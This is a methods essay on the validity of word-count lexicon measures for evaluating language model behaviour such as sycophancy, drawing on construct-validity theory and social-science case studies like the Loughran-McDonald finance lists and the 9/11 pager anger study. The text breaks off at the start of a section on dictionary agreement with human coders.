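# How far word-count measures can be trusted for evaluating model behaviour

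## What does a word count claim to measure, and how can the claim be tested?

Language models are programs that write text in reply to text. The people who build, buy or regulate them want to know how they behave, including whether they insult people, how often they refuse requests and whether they flatter users. One of the simplest ways to find out is to collect many replies and count words in them. A researcher draws up a lexicon, or dictionary, which is a fixed list of words or phrases taken as signs of one thing, and a program counts how often they appear. For example, insults are counted as signs of toxicity, "perhaps" as a sign of hedging, and "great question" as a sign of sycophancy, which is roughly the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each entry on the list is called a marker, and the resulting score is a word-count measure.

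Political scientists and psychologists were counting words in speeches, newspapers and online posts long before chatbots existed. Van Atteveldt, Welbers and van der Velden (2019), in *Studying Political Decision Making With Automatic Text Analysis*, call such rule-based methods the oldest and possibly the most transparent form of automatic text analysis. Researchers usually counted words to measure something else, such as anger, ideology or media bias. A property like this is called a construct, and it is distinct from the score meant to capture it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

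Evaluators of language models often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any such evidence.

### How a count is built

The best-known tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which grew out of research in the early 1990s on language use and health. *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective* (Hunter and Grant, 2025) describes the current version. Its dictionary holds over 12,000 words, word stems, phrases and emoticons, and its makers have tagged each one with one or more of over 100 categories, such as anger or power. The program looks up each word in a text and reports the percentage of all the words that fell into each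 category. LIWC's own dictionaries are proprietary, but free software can do the same with lists that users supply, as the online textbook chapter *Dictionary methods* explains.

A researcher can write a word list from scratch, adapt a published one, or start with a few words and let software propose more. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* suggests words close in meaning to those a user types in, and the user picks from them. People are not especially good at choosing words unaided. Van Atteveldt and colleagues cite a warning from King, Lam and Roberts that researchers often overlook common synonyms of the concept they are searching for. A list of praise phrases that includes "great question" may well lack "what a thoughtful thing to ask".

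Before matching, the program splits the text into words and usually puts everything in lower case. It may also cut words back to a stem, so that "walking" and "walks" count as the same word. An entry then matches either a whole word or, with an asterisk, any word that begins the same way, so "abandon\*" matches "abandoned" and "abandonment". The asterisk saves typing but can also match unrelated words, as when "hell\*" matches "hello". Misspelled words can be missed. One of the practice sentences in *Dictionary methods* contains "abondoned", which "abandon\*" would not match.

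Negation is harder to handle. LIWC has no rule for it, so "happy" scores the same in "happy" and "not happy". A researcher can add one, for instance by ignoring any marker that comes within three words after "not" or "don't". That rule fails on one of Hunter and Grant's examples, "I don't think I am upset", because "upset" comes four words after "don't". Widening the window to five words fixes this, but the rule then wrongly ignores "happy" in "That is not a problem, I am happy to help."

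The last step is usually to divide the count by the length of the text, because longer replies have more room for markers and would otherwise score higher. Two markers give a score of 4 per 100 words in a 50-word reply and 0.5 in a 400-word reply. But if a model opens every reply with the same compliment, its longer replies score lower. Scoring each reply as present or absent avoids that problem but doesn't distinguish one compliment from six. Very short texts give erratic percentages under any word list. For example, a single match in the six-word sentence "The company had terrible financial performance" gives a score of 16.7.

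None of these steps accounts for context. Hunter and Grant give the example of "mad", which LIWC files under anger, though people also write that they are mad about each other. LIWC's developers reply that such errors matter less as the amount of text grows, because a writer who means the cheerful sense of "mad" will probably use other cheerful words nearby. Hunter and Grant doubt that this always holds, since audience, genre and topic all affect which words people choose. The developers' argument also works less well for language models, because it assumes that errors vary across the text. If a chatbot has a stock phrase that LIWC misclassifies, the same error recurs in every reply, and collecting more replies doesn't reduce it.

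Evaluators still have good reasons to like counts. Scoring a million replies takes hardly more work than scoring a thousand. Anyone with the same list and the same texts gets the same numbers. A sceptic can open the list, see which words produced a score, and argue about them, which is difficult with a large trained model. LIWC is only partly open in this way, because it computes four summary scores, including "authenticity", with proprietary formulas. Counts also save less work than they seem to. Van Atteveldt and colleagues insist that a dictionary still needs checking against hand-labelled texts, even when someone else has already validated it on other material.

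### Two replies to one false belief

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics kill viruses and asks whether to take some for the flu. Reply A says, "Great question! Antibiotics do not kill viruses, though, so they will not help with flu." Reply B says, "Yes, ask your doctor for a course and start it today." A researcher scores both for sycophancy using a list of praise phrases that includes "great question". Reply A has one marker in 15 words, or 6.7 per 100 words, and Reply B has none. By this count, A is the more sycophantic reply, although A corrected the user and B went along with the mistake.

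The program correctly found the phrase on its list, and it would find it again if rerun on the same reply. The error lies in treating the score, which shows that the reply contains praise, as evidence enough for the construct, that the reply is sycophantic.

How serious the error is depends on the definition of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from dictionaries and AI research. Merriam-Webster's is "obsequious flattery", which makes reply A very slightly sycophantic. A popular definition among AI researchers, from Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Under that definition B is the sycophantic reply, and the praise count ranks the two replies in the wrong order. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out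 the idea of construct validity, describes a similar disagreement between two imagined psychologists. One defines aggressiveness as open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

Disagreements like this are common in AI evaluation. Of the benchmark definitions that Bean and colleagues found, 47.8% concerned a contested concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should settle the definition before they build anything. Their scheme, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, starts with the background concept, meaning everything people might have in mind when they use a word. The evaluator narrows this to one explicit definition tied to things an observer can see, then builds an instrument and takes measurements. Machine-learning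 researchers, they write, often appear to jump straight from the vague concept to the instrument. An evaluator would make this jump by quickly drawing up a list of praise words and labelling it "sycophancy" without defining the term.

The paper's running example measures how far a system's output demeans social groups by defining linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, counting the occurrences of each, and adding up the counts. People do the counting, and they recognise a pattern by what a sentence means. Counting becomes a problem when string matching replaces these readers, because a writer can compare a group to vermin in words that no list contains.

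### Checking a count against readers

The standard check is human coding, in which people label a sample of the texts by following written instructions. Wallach and colleagues discuss whether to hire linguists, crowdworkers or members of the groups concerned, which examples and counterexamples to put in the instructions, and how to use pilot rounds to find ambiguities. Researchers can then compare the word count with these labels. In an invented example, coders judge 20 of 100 replies sycophantic, and the praise count flags 10.

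| | Count flags the reply | Count does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: sycophantic | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Coders: not sycophantic | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are sycophantic, 5 of 10, or 50%. Recall is the share of sycophantic replies that the count flags, 5 of 20, or 25%. Specificity is the share of non-sycophantic replies that the count does not flag, 75 of 80, or 94%. High specificity means little by itself, because an empty word list would score 100%.

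Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. If recall and specificity stay the same but only 5 replies in 100 are sycophantic, precision falls to about 17%, because false alarms among the other 95 outnumber the few hits. So a precision figure from one collection of texts can't be assumed to hold for another. Figures as low as those in the invented table occur with LIWC, a widely used dictionary. When Hunter and Grant hand-checked it on extremist forum posts by eight users, precision fell to 49.6% and recall to 41.7% in the worst categories.

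Count and coders agree on 80 of the 100 replies. A count that flagged nothing at all would also agree with the coders on 80. Cohen's kappa deals with this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders mark 20% of replies as yes, and the count marks 10%. If the two were unrelated, both would mark yes on 2% of replies and no on 72%, so chance agreement is 74%. Their actual agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a real check of an automatic labeller against one human on 50 items, with three possible labels. The two agreed on 39 items, or 78%, slightly less than in the invented example, but kappa was 0.633 because chance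 alone would have given only about 40% agreement.

These statistics treat the count as a yes or a no. AUROC uses the size of the score. It is the chance that the measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, and guessing gives 0.5. Say two sycophantic replies contain 0 and 2 praise markers, and three other replies contain 0, 0 and 1. The sycophantic reply with two markers outranks all three of the others, while the one with none ties twice and loses once. AUROC is therefore 4 out of 6 pairs, or 0.67. Ties matter for word counts because many replies score zero when the word list is short. For replies A and B alone, with B as the sycophantic one, AUROC is 0.

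### What construct validity adds

All of these numbers depend on treating the coders' labels as correct. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with cases where no such standard exists. In one of their examples, which is much like a word marker, counting the dots in a test figure is taken as evidence that a patient has "compulsive rigidity". Researchers could check this against psychiatrists' ratings, but a psychiatrist might have rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that dot-counting may be just as good, or just as poor, a sample of rigidity as blotter-straightening, so the rating is another imperfect indicator with no special authority.

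They replaced the single criterion with a web of expectations, which they called a nomological network. These expectations cover what the construct should correlate with, what it should be unrelated to, and which people should have more of it. A claim about what a test measures gains support as these expectations prove correct. In their worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That number needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale then supports the anxiety explanation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against the ambition one.

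Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a praise list is valid. The same count can be read as "this model praises its users often" or "this model is sycophantic", and the second reading needs much more evidence. Messick named two main threats to validity: construct underrepresentation, when a measure leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, when the score also moves with something else. He thought both were present in every assessment. The praise count has both because it omits agreement with false beliefs and rises with ordinary good manners.

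A simple equation puts the two parts of a score side by side. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, which in its basic form treats a score *x* as

*x* = λ*f* + *e*

where *f* is the construct, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, and *e* is everything else, from random noise to politeness. If *x* and *f* are on a standard scale, λ² is the share of the variation in scores that the construct accounts for. Nobody observes *f*, so researchers have to work out λ from how different measures relate to one another.

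### Testing the praise count

Coverage is the easiest thing to check, because it requires only a definition and the word list. Rehani and colleagues began with 30 questionnaire items covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. After people had used successive versions to rate conversations between a user and a chatbot, eight items remained, in groups named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. One of the eight, "showed excessive flattery", is about praise. Two others are about whether the chatbot disagreed with the user or questioned the user's assumptions, which a list of compliments can't measure. If most replies that coders call sycophantic contained no praise, that would be strong evidence against using a count of praise words to measure sycophancy. People who know the subject well are often the first to notice such gaps. Wallach and colleagues describe an evaluation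 of demeaning text whose patterns left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", a word unlikely to appear on a list of insults.

Different ways of measuring one construct should also agree with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Praise counts can be tested this way by comparing them with coders' ratings of sycophancy, or with scores on a scale like Rehani's, over a few hundred replies. A correlation near zero would cast doubt on the count, and a negative one, the pattern of replies A and B, would cast more. But a poor result doesn't show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second, or, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the idea of the construct itself. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Among benchmarks meant to measure bias, and among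 those meant to measure refusal, the rankings were often unrelated, and some were negatively correlated. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things.

Agreement between raters can mislead as well. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were. ChatGPT's judgments agreed modestly with the human ones, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35, but each set correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both kinds of rater had treated negation as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted that the pair would exchange details.

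A praise count should also correlate only weakly with measures of other things, such as politeness, enthusiasm or chattiness, a property called discriminant validity. If the count correlated at 0.7 with ratings of politeness and at 0.2 with ratings of sycophancy, the sensible conclusion would be that it measures politeness. Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum share of a test's reliable variation that is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the test has nothing to do with creativity. By the same reasoning, if sycophancy is defined as independent of politeness, a correlation of 0.7 with politeness would mean that at least 49% of the reliable variation in the praise count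 has nothing to do with sycophancy.

Desai and colleagues found this problem in BBQ, a prominent benchmark that gives a model short, ambiguous stories about people and asks questions the stories don't answer. The correct response is "not answerable", and a model can get it wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. The researchers also found that benchmarks resembled one another more if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept. In a joint regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. This matters for word counts because a praise list is most easily compared with another word list. Both scores depend on how wordy and chatty a model is, so their *e* terms in the equation move together, and the two lists could correlate well even if neither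 is closely related to sycophancy.

Sometimes an evaluator knows in advance which of two groups has more of the construct, and can check whether the measure shows the difference. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which its makers tested on church members and on people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have been strong evidence against the scale. They add that too perfect a match should also raise suspicion, since some people stay away from church and still think well of it. For sycophancy, Rehani and colleagues used conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view, and scores on their scale differed between the two. A praise count that did not differ between them would be worthless as a measure of sycophancy. Passing this test would be limited evidence for the count, because the sycophantic chatbot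 was told to flatter. A harder test would compare a chatbot told to endorse everything without compliments with one told to be gracious while correcting mistakes. The count would fail if it scored the gracious one higher, as it does with replies A and B.

The same idea applies to a single reply. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper about language models that grade other models, sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the construct, and should change when a small edit alters the construct. The praise count fails both conditions on reply A. Deleting "Great question!" lowers the score from 6.7 to zero, though the correction is still there. Keeping "Great question!" but replacing the correction with an endorsement of the same length leaves the score unchanged.

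A measure of sycophancy should also predict some of the effects on users that people worry about. An experimenter could show people replies with high or low praise counts and later ask whether they still believe that antibiotics kill viruses. If both groups had given up the false belief equally often, the count would not have predicted this harm. Messick would also consider the consequences of using the score. A developer who trains a model to lower its praise count may end up with one that no longer says "great question" but still recommends antibiotics for a virus. Cronbach and Meehl note that coaching can similarly raise a pupil's test results without improving the pupil's schoolwork. When that happens, they write, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Likewise, a praise count would be a poor measure of sycophancy if it fell in training while coders saw as much sycophancy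 as before.

### Why repeatability settles none of this

A word count gives the same number every time it is run on the same text, which is a real advantage over human coders, who cannot match that consistency. This consistency is called reliability, and a measure can have it while measuring the wrong thing. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a proposal for monitoring whether models comply with regulation, gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every response as compliant, and so is perfectly reliable but never catches a violation. Similarly, the praise count will rank A above B on every run, but repeating the count does not show whether the word list omits agreement, whether it tracks politeness, or whether its high scorers mislead anyone.

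Making a list of markers more consistent can make it a worse measure. A researcher might drop every marker of sycophancy that doesn't correlate with the others and keep ten variants of "great question". The remaining markers would correlate strongly but cover less of sycophancy than the original list did. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that it supports a test only if the theory of the trait implies that the items should correlate.

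Pita extends the argument to agreement between coders. A language model that labels texts just as trained people do is a reliable coder, but it may have reached the labels through a surface feature that accompanies the construct rather than through the construct itself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that, in a comparison restricted to steady judges, they scored 0.945 for stability under edits that should not matter and 0.319 for responding to edits that should. A word count is an extreme case of the same imbalance. Apart from changes in length, an edit affects it only by adding or removing a listed phrase, so the count misses the reversal in meaning when "do not kill viruses" becomes "do kill viruses".

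## How have word counts misled social scientists?

Social scientists have relied on word lists for decades, but researchers have only occasionally checked which words produced a score. Four such checks, in finance, psychology, well-being research and political communication, are useful to anyone who plans to count words in a chatbot's replies. The main reason the counts failed was different in each case.

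### Company reports and the Harvard list

Publicly traded US companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the stock-market regulator. Finance researchers wanted to know whether the tone of such documents affects share prices, and many measured tone by counting words that the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary lists as negative. One attraction was that someone else had drawn up the list, so researchers could not pick words to suit a hypothesis. But its makers had written it for psychology and sociology.

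Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the Harvard dictionary's list of negative words to 50,115 10-Ks (company annual reports) from 1994 to 2008, about 2.5 billion words in all. They first added inflected forms, such as "accidents" for "accident", which expanded the list from 2,005 entries to 4,187. They estimated that 73.8% of the occurrences counted as negative were of words that typically have no negative meaning in a company report. "Tax" was the most frequent, followed by "costs". "Capital", "liabilities" and "foreign", which companies usually use just to describe their business, also ranked high. So did "board" and "vice", which in a 10-K mostly refer to boards of directors and vice-presidents.

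The 73.8% is a share of occurrences, not of entries on the list. Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up more than a quarter of the total, and only "loss" is negative. The figure also depends on how Loughran and McDonald judged each word's usual meaning, since they did not read every occurrence in context. Some of their decisions are debatable, such as treating "risk" as neutral, but others, such as not counting "vice" as negative, are hard to dispute.

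Counting "taxes" as negative adds noise, which makes it harder to detect a link between tone and anything else. Counting "mine" as negative does more harm, because mining companies use the word far more than banks do. It was the most frequent "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it accounted for over 25% of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation. "Cancer" was the tenth most frequent for drug makers, and "crude" was the seventh for oil companies. A researcher who uses this score to compare firms from different industries is partly comparing the industries, and could mistake an industry's poor year for an effect of tone.

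Loughran and McDonald built a replacement by examining every word that appeared in at least 5% of the filings and considering how companies were most likely to use it. They produced six lists.

| List | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,337 | felony, litigation, misstatement, restated |
| Positive | 353 | achieve, efficient, profitable |
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, fluctuate |
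| Litigious | 731 | claimant, testimony, tort |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly |

About half the words on the new negative list also appear on the expanded Harvard one. Loughran and McDonald made the main lists long because managers who learned that a few words depressed share prices would avoid them. Only the positive list has a rule for negation, because companies often put bad news in negated positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely put good news in negated negative ones ("not downgraded"). The lists are still in use, and the February 2024 release of the *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year each word joined or left a category.

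If investors respond to tone, gloomier reports should be followed by worse returns. Loughran and McDonald sorted the filings into five groups by their share of negative words and compared stock returns, relative to the market, over the four days from filing. Returns fell from each group to the next with the new list but showed no consistent pattern with the Harvard list. The difference held in a regression that controlled for firm size, industry and other factors. The t-statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its uncertainty and conventionally needs to be about 2 in size, was −2.64 for the new list and −1.35 for the Harvard list. Only the new list tracked returns, but scores from the two lists correlated at 0.70, so a researcher who checked one against the other would have found the agreement reassuring.

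The new list's advantage was modest in absolute terms, as the regressions explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns. In news stories about companies, the two lists performed almost equally well (their correlations with same-day returns were −0.039 and −0.044), so the Harvard list's weakness in 10-Ks does not fully carry over to other business writing.

Even with a suitable word list, a count may predict one thing when a journalist writes the text and the opposite when an interested party writes it. Earlier researchers had found that negative words in news stories preceded disappointing company earnings. In 10-Ks, Loughran and McDonald found with both lists that more negative words preceded earnings that beat analysts' expectations. They suggest that managers may write gloomily to lower expectations, which independent journalists have no reason to do.

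### Anger in pager messages

In November 2009 WikiLeaks published the messages that people and machines had sent to American pagers around 11 September 2001. The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff treated them as a record of how Americans felt during the attacks. According to Mainz University's press release on their study, *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), the data held 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from over 85,000 pagers. The psychologists divided the day into short blocks and used LIWC to calculate the percentage of words in each block that expressed sadness, anxiety or anger.

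Time's *Charting the Emotions of 9/11* reported that anger words rose from about 0.25% of the text at 8:45 a.m., when the first plane hit, to nearly 2.5% by the end of the period. Anxiety rose and fell with the news, and sadness changed little. The psychologists concluded that Americans had grown steadily angrier, and suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11* that this anger might help explain later acts of discrimination and confrontational policy.

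Other psychologists, interviewed by the magazine Pacific Standard for *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001*, cautioned that pager users might not be typical Americans, and one wanted to see the same counts for 10 September. These doubts were sensible, but the main problem turned out to be automated messages in the data.

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University who studies courage, had downloaded the data to look for signs of bravery. LIWC reports totals, but she opened the file in a spreadsheet and saw the messages line by line, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*. Thousands of them were almost identical automatic requests to reboot a computer, and each contained the word "CRITICAL", meaning urgent. LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word, presumably because critical people disparage things.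 Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found that 5,974 of the 16,624 anger words in the text messages (35.9%) came from reboot requests to a single pager.

The requests contained about a third of the anger words, but they could create most of the trend because of when they arrived. The first went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 every five minutes. The total number of text messages fell from the afternoon onwards, so the requests made up a growing share, reaching about one in six in the last five minutes. When Pury removed the requests, the correlation between the time of day and anger words per message dropped from 0.84 to 0.20.

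The Mainz team had removed technical codes and addressing information, keeping about 29% of the material, and had counted only words in LIWC's dictionary. That last step did not exclude "critical", because the dictionary includes it.

Part of the original finding remained. Messages sent after the first attack still contained about twice as many anger words as earlier ones (0.039 per message against 0.019). But the steady rise disappeared, with a negligible correlation of 0.08 between anger words and time from the attack onwards.

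Back, Küfner and Egloff accepted the correction to their study in *Automatic or the people?* (2011). In their reply, which Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes at length, they wrote that they had not expected "emotionally irrelevant, automatically generated messages" to count as anger and to increase so sharply during the day. They conceded that this had distorted their results for anger, but said it had not affected those for sadness or anxiety. They also pointed out that Pury, too, had found a strong increase in anger after the first attack. This is a fair defence of their remaining results, but they gave up the claim that had attracted attention, which was that anger kept building all day.

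### Cheerful words in unhappy counties

The pager error involved one message to one pager, but a few ordinary words can distort a word count as badly when millions of people use them. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether tweets could show how happy different parts of the United States are. It compared over a billion tweets with known locations from 2009 to 2015 against 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey of well-being, county by county, across 1,208 counties.

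People in happier counties used fewer words from LIWC's positive emotion list, the opposite of what one would expect. The list's score correlated at −0.21 with life satisfaction. A different tool, LabMT, did slightly worse at −0.27. It averages the ratings that volunteers or paid raters gave to some 10,000 common words on a scale from sad to happy. Reweighting both samples to match the census left the pattern largely unchanged, as did comparing counties only with others in the same state.

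Much of the error came from the words "lol", "love" and "good". They made up about 25% of all matches to LIWC's positive list, and counties where people used them more tended to be less happy. When Jaidka and colleagues deleted the three words, the list's correlation with happiness, which the survey measured separately, rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Deleting 15 words from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16.

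A list with hundreds of entries can depend on three of them because of Zipf's law. In most large bodies of text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. If the words in a 600-word list followed this rule exactly, the top three would account for 26% of all matches and the bottom 300 for only 10%. The score mostly reflects the few words at the top, even though the person who wrote the list may have thought equally hard about every entry. LIWC's guidance for people who build their own lists makes the same point and recommends checking the average frequency of each word as well as the total for the category.

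That explains why these words had so much weight, but not why they were more common in less happy counties. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people use "lol" and similar words for flirting, irony, sarcasm and sympathy as well as amusement. The misleading positive words were also more common in the South and Southeast, and their use varied with income. Controlling for income and education weakened most of the associations between language and well-being. Negative words could also mislead. "Frustrating", "embarrassing" and "critical", the word from the reboot messages, were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

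The study also compared 2,321 individual Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions. Among them, LIWC's positive score correlated with well-being at 0.04, which is in the expected direction but so weak that the score is almost no help in estimating any one person's well-being. Results for individuals and counties can differ in sign. Suppose that within each of two counties the happier residents write "love" slightly more often than their neighbours, but everyone in the poorer, less happy county writes it more often than everyone in the richer one. Use of the word would then correlate positively with happiness within each county, even though the county that used it more was less happy. The platform may also explain some of the difference, since the individual data came from Facebook and the county data from Twitter.

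An evaluator comparing two chatbots is in a similar position to someone comparing two counties. Among one model's replies, those with more warm words might really be warmer, but a model that uses more warm words on average than another might just have a habit of writing "love".

Deleting frequent words is a crude remedy. Jaidka and colleagues identified the misleading words using the same survey they then used to measure the improvement, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Even after the deletions, the score had a correlation of 0.13 with happiness, which means it accounted for less than 2% of the variation between counties. A list called PERMA, which its makers had restricted to less ambiguous words, correlated with well-being in the expected direction without such deletions.

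Loughran and McDonald tried a gentler method, which keeps every word but reduces the influence of common ones. It gives each word in a document the weight

*w* = (1 + log *tf*) / (1 + log *a*) × log(*N* / *df*)

where *tf* is how often the word appears in the document, *a* is an average word count that adjusts for document length, *N* is the number of documents, and *df* is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word that appears 100 times in a report counts only 5.6 times as much as one that appears once. The last factor is about 0.1 for a word in 90% of the reports and 8.5 for a word in one report in 5,000.

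With these weights, the Harvard list predicted returns after 10-K filings as well as the new list did. Loughran and McDonald still recommended the new list, because "mine" still identifies mining companies even with a lower weight. But in a separate test on share-offering documents, weighting weakened both lists' correlations with the discount at which companies sold their shares.

### Thirty-seven scores for one hypothesis

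Researchers who want to measure sentiment can choose from many published word lists, and most look reasonable. To show how much the choice matters, Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, calculated 37 scores from eight dictionaries for all 2,246,177 articles the *New York Times* published from June 1980 to January 2006. The dictionaries included LIWC and the General Inquirer, which uses the Harvard lists. Researchers had used most of these scores on news before, although some of the dictionaries had other purposes, such as sorting product reviews or measuring moral language.

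They then ran 37 tests of the same hypothesis, that unusually positive or negative news is followed by unusually high or low approval ratings for the US president. For each score they used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another that already use the second series' own past. They were deliberately imitating p-hacking, which means running many analyses and keeping those with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

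Nine of the 37 scores passed. A researcher using LIWC's positive emotion score would have reported a clear effect (p = 0.001), but one using its negative emotion score would have found none (p = 0.984). Results also differed between the two formulas for tone in Lexicoder, a dictionary that its developers built for news and checked against human coding. Subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words gave a highly significant result, but doing the same with their shares of the text gave p = 0.216.

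Luck alone would be expected to produce some significant results. In 37 independent tests of a false hypothesis, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³⁷, or about 85%. But these scores were not independent, and nine significant results is well above the two or so that luck would typically produce. Chan and colleagues did not know the true relationship between news and approval, so they could not say which results were wrong. The 37 answers could not all be right if the scores measured the same thing, but the scores mostly did not measure the same thing. The median correlation between pairs of scores meant to capture positive sentiment was only 0.067.

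Where scores did agree, the reason was often article length. The General Inquirer's positive and negative scores correlated at 0.85, although they measure opposites, because both were raw counts, which rise with length. Chan and colleagues also extracted the single dimension that best summarised all 37 scores. It correlated at −0.933 with length, when ideally it would have reflected sentiment.

Length also affected the test of the hypothesis, because article length alone predicted presidential approval (p < 0.001). Newspapers may write longer articles when an issue is important, which has nothing to do with emotional tone. Six of the nine significant scores had not been adjusted for length, and only one of them remained significant after Chan and colleagues divided them by article length. That score comes from a dictionary of moral language and counts words about harm, such as "war", "suffering"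 and "attack". It probably measures how much the newspaper wrote about conflict, which earlier research had linked to presidential approval. The other three significant scores came from LIWC and were already percentages, though LIWC's anxiety score still correlated slightly with length.

Chan and colleagues drew four recommendations from this:

1. Choose a dictionary that suits the task, and check it for words that indicate a topic when the aim is to measure emotion.
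2. Validate it again on the texts in question, whatever its developers found on theirs.
3. Use scores adjusted for length, then check whether length still affects the scores or the outcome.
4. Don't use several dictionaries to test the same hypothesis, and if possible publish the analysis plan in advance.

The second recommendation takes a lot of work. Chan and colleagues cite a suggestion that people should label at least 1% of the texts by hand, which for their own collection would have meant more than 22,000 articles. They argue that a researcher facing that much labelling might do better to build a new tool for the one study, and they compare such single-use tools to disposable syringes. A smaller study they mention, with 19,367 articles, would need only 194 labelled under the same rule.

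Chan and colleagues' fourth recommendation is open to dispute. They discourage researchers from using a second dictionary to check the first, as some do, because the two may measure different things, or may agree only because both depend on length. But most of the danger comes from running several dictionaries and reporting only the one that worked. In their own study, Chan and colleagues ran 37 and reported them all, which was very informative. They do accept using several in exploratory work if the researchers document every one.

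They also put some dictionaries at a disadvantage that a careful user would avoid. They used raw counts for the General Inquirer and the moral dictionary because earlier studies had done so. When they repeated their summary of the scores with adjusted counts, the link with length was much weaker. Researchers can therefore avoid part of the length problem by adjusting the counts, though published studies had not always done so.

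### Four ways for a count to fail

These cases show four kinds of failure, each of which calls for a different check.

A word count can include a listed word that the writer uses in a different sense, such as "vice" in "vice-president". Researchers can address this by ranking the words by how much each contributes to the score, then reading examples in context, starting from the top. Loughran and McDonald could do this because the Harvard list is public.

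In a word count, one message copied many times looks like many separate pieces of evidence. Pury recommends analysing individual messages instead of pooled text and looking for false matches that recur. With chatbots, however, a stock sentence that appears in a thousand replies may be a real habit of the model. Comparing the full count with one that includes each distinct sentence only once shows how much of a score comes from such repetition.

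**Dominance of frequent words.** The score is named after a broad category but mostly reflects a few common words in it. An evaluator can test whether a conclusion depends on those words by removing the top three or so and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

**Free choice among lists.** Another defensible word list, or another formula for scoring the same list, would have given a different answer. Choosing the list and formula before seeing any results prevents an evaluator from picking whichever gives a convenient answer, but it doesn't make the list valid.

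The failures can also combine. The reboot messages misled the Mainz team because LIWC counted "critical" in the wrong sense and because a machine repeated the word thousands of times. Either fault alone would have had a small effect.

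## How closely do dictionaries agree with trained human coders?

People found the errors with company reports, pager messages and county happiness by looking at the words behind a result, but those cases don't show how often word counts go wrong. To measure this, several teams had people label hundreds or thousands of texts and then ran dictionaries over the same texts. Ready-made dictionaries mostly judged individual texts badly, though some did much better when researchers averaged their scores over many texts.

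### The tone of economic news

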